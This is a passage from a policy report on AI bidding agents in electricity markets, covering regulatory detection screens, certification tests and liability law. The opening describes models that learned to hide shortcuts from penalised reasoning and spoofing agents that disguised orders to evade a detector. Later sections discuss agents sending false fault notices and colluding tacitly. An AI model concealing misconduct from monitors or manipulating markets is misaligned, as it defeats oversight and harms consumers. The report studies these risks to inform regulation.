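Penalising the visible signs of misconduct can remove them without stopping the misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which penalising a model's written reasoning made it mention shortcuts less often without making it take fewer. Similarly, a developer who penalised a trading agent for writing about price wars could end up with an agent that mentions them less in its notes but sets the same prices.

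Trading agents can also learn to disguise their orders. Byrd cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent, trained against a detector, learned to make its activity look like market making. Market making is the legitimate business of offering both to buy and to sell.

Written reasoning may be a poor guide even without such pressure. When Riemer and colleagues adjusted their model's internal activity in either direction, its pricing ranged from nearly competitive to highly collusive. But a copy of the same model that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% across that range. Lee and Park found a different problem in their three-seller market, where GPT-5's reasoning accurately reflected which competitors influenced its prices, but those prices were still above the competitive level.

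A developer can look for concealment by keeping a second check out of training. Suppose the detector used in training stops flagging Firm A's agent, but engineers who inspect the plant find as many false fault reports as before. The agent has then learned to avoid the detector. If the developer also trains against the inspections, they become less useful as an independent check.

### Tests and certificates

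Simulation could reveal some of these failures before the agent handles real money. A tester could apply the earlier test of intention to Firm A's agent by checking whether it stops reporting false faults once they no longer affect the price. Byrd recommends simulating the other traders' reactions as well.

Riemer and colleagues propose making such tests compulsory. Agents that reason in text would need a certificate, based on their behaviour in representative situations, before they could make decisions that affect markets. Firms would have to show that their agents do not undermine competition. Riemer and colleagues leave the full test to later work, but they specify that the test material must not be public.

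Critics could object that simulated markets are too simple to predict real behaviour. Riemer and colleagues answer that real markets offer agents more ways to coordinate, such as seasonal patterns and stable sets of competitors. That is plausible, but real markets also have changing costs and varied software, which can disrupt coordination. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) raises the more serious objection that an agent's behaviour depends on the market's rules and on the other agents in it. In its simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on which rule the market used.

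The results from Keppo and colleagues support this objection. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model kept prices 22% above the competitive level in pairs, 36% in groups of three and 3% in groups of five. When one of these agents was paired with a Q-learning agent, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. An agent could therefore pass a test with five sellers but be harmful where a full power line leaves only two or three sellers.

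A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Garra's results changed greatly with the last part of the prompt, so a certificate for a model means little if the owner can rewrite its instructions. An agent that continues to learn after the test can change even if its instructions stay the same. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers themselves could be incompetent or captured by the firms they assess, citing the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices.

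### Why a firm might refuse

Restraint can reduce profits. Byrd's guided agents earned about a third as much as the one that spoofed, and GPT-5-mini agents with the instruction against collusion sold at close to cost. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that outsiders may be unable to verify whether a firm has added one.

Whether rivals show the same restraint matters more for some tricks than for others. An honest company in a demand response programme can lose all its sales to a competitor that inflates its baselines, so it might welcome a restraint that applied to everyone. But a generator such as Firm A gives up €1,600 an hour when it stops withholding, even if all its rivals are honest, and if a rival withholds instead, A benefits from the higher price. A would therefore not stop voluntarily even if every rival did. It would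 need to expect a fine, or some other loss, larger than the profit it gives up.

Suppliers of bidding software face a similar problem, because battery owners compare them on revenue. Riemer and colleagues expect competition between AI suppliers to favour the agents that find high prices fastest. But a common standard could be easier to introduce where a few suppliers dominate. In Australia, if only Tesla and Fluence built a restraint into their software, it would cover most of the battery capacity whose supplier is known.

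## Can regulators detect it, and who is responsible?

Regulators can find suspicious bids easily enough, but bids alone seldom prove that an agent withheld power or misled anyone. If regulators do prove a breach, the firm that used the agent is usually responsible, even if nobody told the software to break a rule. The largest legal gap is that competition law often doesn't cover competing agents that keep prices high without any agreement.

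### What a regulator can see

A regulator normally has the bids, market prices, each plant's metered output, outage notices and the operator's instructions. It usually lacks each plant's real costs, the forecast behind a battery's offer and the bidding software, though it can often demand them once it opens an investigation. In competition cases, for example, Ofgem can raid offices and require firms to hand over documents, according to its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026).

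The motive for a bid may lie in another market. A firm that buys power at a loss to move a benchmark price looks careless unless the regulator knows about the contract through which the firm profits. The Australian Energy Regulator has issued an order to collect more information on contracts, and Tesla expects this information to show how contract markets interact with the real-time auction.

The number of bids alone makes detection difficult. Australia's National Electricity Market received well over a million bids in October 2021, according to AEMC's *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff study from September 2025. Some battery and renewable plants rebid several times within a five-minute interval. Investigators cannot read every bid, so they use screens, which are automatic tests that pick out cases for closer study. Even a screen that flagged one bid in a thousand would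 have produced more than 1,000 cases that month.

### Four screens and their false alarms

| Screen | What it can reveal | Honest conduct it can flag | Misconduct it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers against estimated cost | Firm A asks €90 for power that costs €20 | A battery saves its charge for the evening | A firm keeps capacity off the market |
| Output against available capacity | A plant stands idle at a profitable price | A plant sits behind a full power line | A false fault notice lowers the reported capacity |
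| Consumption before paid events | A home inflates its baseline | A family buys an electric car | The comparison homes inflate theirs too |
| Responses to competitors' price cuts | A short price war restores high prices | Competitors simply match prices | Nobody ever undercuts |

The cost screen depends on an estimate of each plant's costs. Suppose a regulator assumes that a gas plant burns two units of fuel for each unit of electricity. With gas at €30 per MWh, the estimated cost is €60 per MWh of electricity, and the screen flags offers above €72, or 20% over the estimate. An older plant that burns two and a half units has a real cost of €75, so the screen flags it every day even if its owner offers at cost. Raising the margin to 50% would clear the older plant, but the owner of the efficient plant could then offer at €90 without being flagged.

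Outage notices are easier to judge as a pattern than one at a time. Suppose Firm A reports faults in 2% of ordinary hours and in 6% of the hours when losing 20 MW would double the price. The increase is suspicious, but prices are often highest in extreme weather, when equipment also fails more often. If similar plants whose owners had nothing to gain went from 2% to 3% in the same hours, the weather would explain only part of A's increase. An engineer would still have to inspect the plant to prove that a particular report was false.

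Screening households produces many more false alarms than real cases if cheating is rare. In a hypothetical programme, 1,000 of 100,000 households inflate their baselines. A screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 900 cheating households and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged households would be honest.

Comparing whole companies works better than comparing individual homes. If individual homes typically differ from the average by 1 kWh, the averages of two groups of 10,000 homes would typically differ by only about 0.014 kWh by chance. A company whose customers used even 0.1 kWh more on average at seven o'clock would stand out. Its customers might own more heat pumps, so the regulator would have to compare them with similar homes elsewhere. It could also check whether the extra consumption stops when the homes leave the programme, since leaving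 gives honest customers no reason to use less.

The price-cut screen is the hardest to use. Researchers can force a simulated agent to undercut its competitors and watch how they respond, but a regulator can hardly order a live firm to do this. It has to wait for a new competitor to enter or for a learning agent to experiment with a lower price. AEMC's staff explain that the methods that need only market data rely on such experiments. An agent that has stopped exploring no longer runs them. Competitors may also cut their prices together when gas prices fall and raise them together when gas prices rise, which can look like a price war followed by a truce.

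### Why detection can cost too much

AEMC's staff describe the policy choice as a "trilemma". Waiting until agents collude would leave consumers paying higher prices in the meantime. Detecting collusion may be prohibitively expensive, if it is possible at all. Banning AI or pricing algorithms would lose benefits such as faster decisions and easier entry for small firms.

Inspecting the software may not get around the problem. The staff cite the economist Matteo Courthoud's finding that an agent's inputs may not reveal whether it can learn to collude.

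Courthoud also proposed a test that retrains one firm's agent while leaving its competitors' agents unchanged. In simulations, the retrained agent usually found a more profitable strategy only if the agents had been colluding, because it learned to exploit the others' restraint. The staff doubt that a regulator could demand this of a real firm, which would have to discard everything its agent had learned and pay for new training. At the pace of the Q-learning agents described earlier, retraining could also take roughly eight years of five-minute auctions. Retraining in a simulation would be quicker, but the firm could dispute whether the simulation resembled the market.

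For an optimiser, an investigator could replay an old decision instead. For example, the battery owner who forecast an evening price of €50 but asked €90 in the afternoon also owned a wind farm. The investigator would load the saved forecast and battery charge, remove the wind farm's profit from the software's goal and rerun the software. If the offer fell to about €50, the wind farm's profit was the reason for the high price. This is the behavioural test of intention described earlier, but it works only if the firm kept the data and the exact version of the software. A learning agent changes its own parameters as it trades, so its owner would have to save copies regularly.

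The staff suggest that bids could state whether the participant used AI or an automatic rebidder, so that the regulator could compare participants who use these tools with those who don't. This would be cheap but probably not very informative, since automated software already makes the vast majority of rebids by batteries and renewable plants. Naming the software's supplier and version would help more, because the evidence from Australian batteries points to shared software. The staff also recommend a working group with the AER and the national competition authority.

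Tesla objects that nobody has found a clear defect in the rebidding rules. It sees the main problem as the AER's capacity to handle data and recommends better analytical tools. It also explains that a battery must resubmit a full day's bids after even a small change in its charge, and suggests that resubmissions cover only 12 hours. That could reduce the data without restricting honest bids.

Tesla is less convincing on competition. It says its software cannot coordinate with others without explicit human input, and that new owners are entering the market. Traditional companies that both generate and retail power won only two of the 16 projects in a recent government tender, with 0.5 of the 4.13 gigawatts. But batteries with different owners may not compete independently if they share bidding software. Tesla says it would welcome independent verification that its algorithm bids separately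 for each battery, and a regulator could accept that offer without restricting anyone's bidding.

### Whose belief counts?

Australian rules forbid false or misleading bids, and allow participants to change a bid only when they become aware of a change in material conditions. AEMC's staff argue that generators still have a great deal of freedom, because they may rebid based on an expectation that is neither likely nor reasonable, as long as they really hold it. An investigator then has to establish what the generator believed at the time.

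Suppose a battery's software moves 20 MW from an €80 price band to a €300 band at 5:40 pm and gives "higher evening forecast" as the reason. The evening price turns out to be €85. On this view, the rebid was honest if the saved forecast was €310, even though that forecast was poor, but the stated reason was false if the saved forecast was €90.

A Q-learning agent may have no forecast to check. It moved the capacity because that action had the highest value in its table, and its owner may have had no opinion about the evening price. The staff heard that some trading teams leave one person on duty overnight, or nobody if they use an auto-bidder, which breaches the rules. If an agent explores by rebidding at random, its owner can hardly cite a change in material conditions as the reason.

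The staff's reading may be too generous to generators. The same clause also treats a bid as misleading if the generator had no reasonable basis for what the bid represented, so a regulator can examine that basis as well as the generator's sincerity. Generators must record, at the time, the information behind a decision, the basis of the strategy and who authorised its use. These records matter more when software makes the decision, because an investigator can't question a bidding program about its reasons as they could a person. But the staff's impression is that the rebid files produced by one major program are compliant but simplistic, and contain little information.

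### What the law says about intent

The laws differ most in whether a regulator must prove a guilty state of mind.

| Law | What the regulator must prove | Would it cover profit-seeking software that nobody told to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and British REMIT | A misleading signal or an artificial price | Probably |
| EU algorithmic trading rules (2024) | Missing controls, records or notification | Yes, even if it misled nobody |
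| US anti-manipulation rule | Fraud, committed intentionally or recklessly | Only if people knew or ignored an obvious risk |
| Australian bidding rules | A false or misleading bid | Unclear, because software may have no belief |
| Australian competition act | Dishonesty, bad faith or a purpose of manipulating spot prices | Difficult to prove |

REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy trading, prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator does not have to prove intent for this kind of manipulation, so an agent that learned to place orders only to cancel them could put its owner in breach, even if the owner had asked only for profit. Intent does matter when an attempt at manipulation fails. Spreading false information to the market, such as Firm A's fault notice, is a breach if the sender knew or should have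 known that the information was false.

Withholding is harder to classify as manipulation when the firm makes no false statement. If Firm A openly asks €90 for its last 20 MW, the regulator has to show that the resulting price is artificial, and A can reply that sellers are free to choose their prices.

The EU amended REMIT in 2024 to require algorithmic traders to have effective risk controls and trading limits, prevent their systems from sending erroneous orders or breaking the manipulation rules, keep records, and notify the authorities that they trade by algorithm. A national regulator can ask for a description of their strategies and controls. These duties avoid the problem of proving intent, because a firm can breach them by running an agent without adequate limits, whatever the agent does. Few registered participants had notified the authorities, so enforcement starts from a weak position.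 Great Britain kept the older version of REMIT when it left the EU, so the 2024 duties do not apply there.

The US rule dates from 2006 and follows the law on securities fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must show that somebody acted intentionally or recklessly, and negligence is not enough. If Firm A's managers never learned that the agent was reporting false faults, FERC would struggle to prove fraud. If an engineer warned them and they left the agent running because profits were good, FERC would have a strong case for recklessness. A separate rule requires many electricity sellers to give market operators accurate information, regardless of intent, though a seller can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. A false fault notice is therefore easier to punish in the US than silent withholding.

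The energy provisions of Australia's competition act forbid a generator to bid, or fail to bid, dishonestly or for the purpose of manipulating the spot price. A firm that told its agent only to "maximise profit" could deny any such purpose. The replay test could show that the agent withheld power only because the price would rise, but a court would still have to accept the software's purpose as the firm's. A government-commissioned review also proposed a ban on manipulating one market to profit in another. Tesla supports the aim, but warns of heavy compliance costs and wants to see the results of the AER's new data collection first.

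### Who answers for the agent

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tells companies that they are responsible for the AI tools they choose to deploy or buy, and that using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach. It can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking licence conditions or competition law. IT directors and managers can also be personally responsible under competition law, and a court can disqualify a company director for up to 15 years.

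A fine on that scale could deter misconduct even if detection is poor. Suppose a firm with a turnover of £50 million gains £160,000 a year from false fault notices. If it would lose that gain and pay a £5 million fine when caught, cheating is profitable on average only when the chance of detection is below about 3%. The calculation assumes the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. It also assumes that the law covers the conduct, so it doesn't apply to tacit collusion.

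The developer's responsibility depends mostly on its contract. Ofgem expects firms to divide the risks clearly among their suppliers, so a battery owner might recover part of a fine from a supplier whose software caused the breach. The owner would still answer to the regulator, because a firm can't outsource its accountability. A developer is more exposed if it places the bids itself, since REMIT's ban on manipulation applies to anyone who manipulates the market, or if it uses one client's confidential data to set a competitor's bids.

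Households are unlikely to be the main target of enforcement. In the Demand Flexibility Service, the company that signed a family up must prevent inflated baselines. If the company's software charges the battery at seven to raise the payment, the family may not know. But a family that set up its own software to do this, or falsely said it had no battery, might have to repay the money and, if it lied deliberately, could face a fraud claim.

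### High prices without an agreement

Competition law in all these places focuses mainly on agreements and contacts between competitors. Britain's Competition Act, for example, prohibits anti-competitive agreements and, separately, the abuse of a dominant position. A firm that sets its own price after watching its competitors has usually not broken the first prohibition, even if prices stay high as a result. Two Q-learning agents that punish each other's price cuts have exchanged no promises or messages. To stop them, a court would have to tell each owner to ignore competitors when setting prices, which no sensible seller can do.

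Agents that write to each other are easier to catch than agents that don't. The simulated metal sellers that discussed prices behaved much more like an ordinary cartel, and Ofgem warns that using AI to exchange commercially sensitive information could break the law. Shared software is an intermediate case. The case against its users would be stronger if they knew that the program was protecting the profits of the supplier's other clients.

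Ofgem also says that AI could breach the ban on agreements if its effect is to fix bids or prices. The act still requires an agreement or some form of coordination, and the guidance cannot extend it, although Ofgem's statement, read alone, suggests that the outcome is enough.

The rule on dominant firms might apply to Firm A, which can raise the price alone. In 2008, the German company E.ON agreed to sell about 5,000 MW of power stations after the European Commission raised concerns that it had withheld capacity. Such cases require proof that the firm is dominant, which is harder to show if it has market power only when a transmission line is full. In the US, a monopolist that gained its position lawfully can generally charge a high price.

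J. Chan argued in the *UNSW Law Journal* in 2021 that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. AEMC's staff are more cautious, saying that it is unclear whether the law applies and that no court has tested it. They report that Chan proposed requiring generators to tell the competition authority about changes to their algorithms, and allowing firms to be held liable even without an agreement between them if economic analysis showed coordination and they knew of it but took no reasonable steps to stop it.

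The first proposal requires deciding what counts as a change. A learning agent in the five-minute market could alter its table 288 times a day. Reporting every update would be useless, and reporting only new software would miss most of what the agent learns. The staff expect both over-reporting and under-reporting, and warn that the cost could discourage firms from using helpful technology.

Chan's second proposal addresses the real gap because it replaces proof of an agreement with a duty to act. Its weakness is that economists still disagree about how to tell collusion from market power or failed learning. Requiring awareness could also reward firms that avoid examining their own agents. Adding "or should have known", as REMIT does for false information, would reduce that incentive, but firms would then need to know which tests a careful owner should run.

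### Britain's position in 2026

Britain has chosen to rely on existing law while it gathers evidence. Yu's review makes recommendations in four areas: risk-based grid operation and planning, consumer benefits from AI-driven flexibility, governance for increasing autonomy, and faster use of proven tools. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that Yu wants continuing risk assessments to guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036, and a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. Such a centre could also run bidding agents in simulated markets, though most of the reported recommendations concern the grid, not traders' conduct.

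Yu reported in a June update that the government planned to respond before the end of 2026 in an AI strategy for clean energy. Yu also found that unclear rules on testing and accountability can make companies avoid AI even when the technology is ready. Clearer liability could therefore help honest firms as well as restrain dishonest ones.

In guidance issued in May, Ofgem treats the existing rules as adequate and advises firms on good practice. Firms should keep an audit trail showing that they checked their AI for breaches of competition law, and should be able to assure the authorities that it is not acting anti-competitively. This standard is demanding because Ofgem also says that AI systems, including those based on reinforcement learning, cannot be fully tested or completely explained, so a firm could show that it looked for collusion and found none, but not that its agent will never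 collude.

Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* is a consultation on how much checking is enough and whether to introduce good practice guidance. Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) opposes a new assurance regime before the evidence justifies one. The consultancy argues that controls can remove much of the benefit of AI. For trading systems, it suggests that firms record breached limits, near misses, effects on the market and how often people override the software. It also warns that human review proves little if the reviewer lacks the time or authority to intervene.

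These records would help a regulator investigate one firm, but might not reveal a problem that several firms share. Frontier accepts that Ofgem may be better placed to spot patterns caused by common models, data or suppliers. That weakens the argument for waiting, because Ofgem can't find such patterns unless it collects comparable records from many firms before anyone complains.

The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), a call for evidence that closed on 6 November, describes a harder case, in which hundreds of agents respond to the same signal at once and cause a local price anomaly. Each owner might have followed every rule and had no reason to expect the result. The government asked how anyone can remain accountable for such outcomes, and whether current markets can cope with coordination at machine speed. Ofgem's principle that each firm answers for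 its own AI works when one agent sends a false notice, but offers little help when no firm has done anything wrong. The remedy may then have to be a change in the market's rules.
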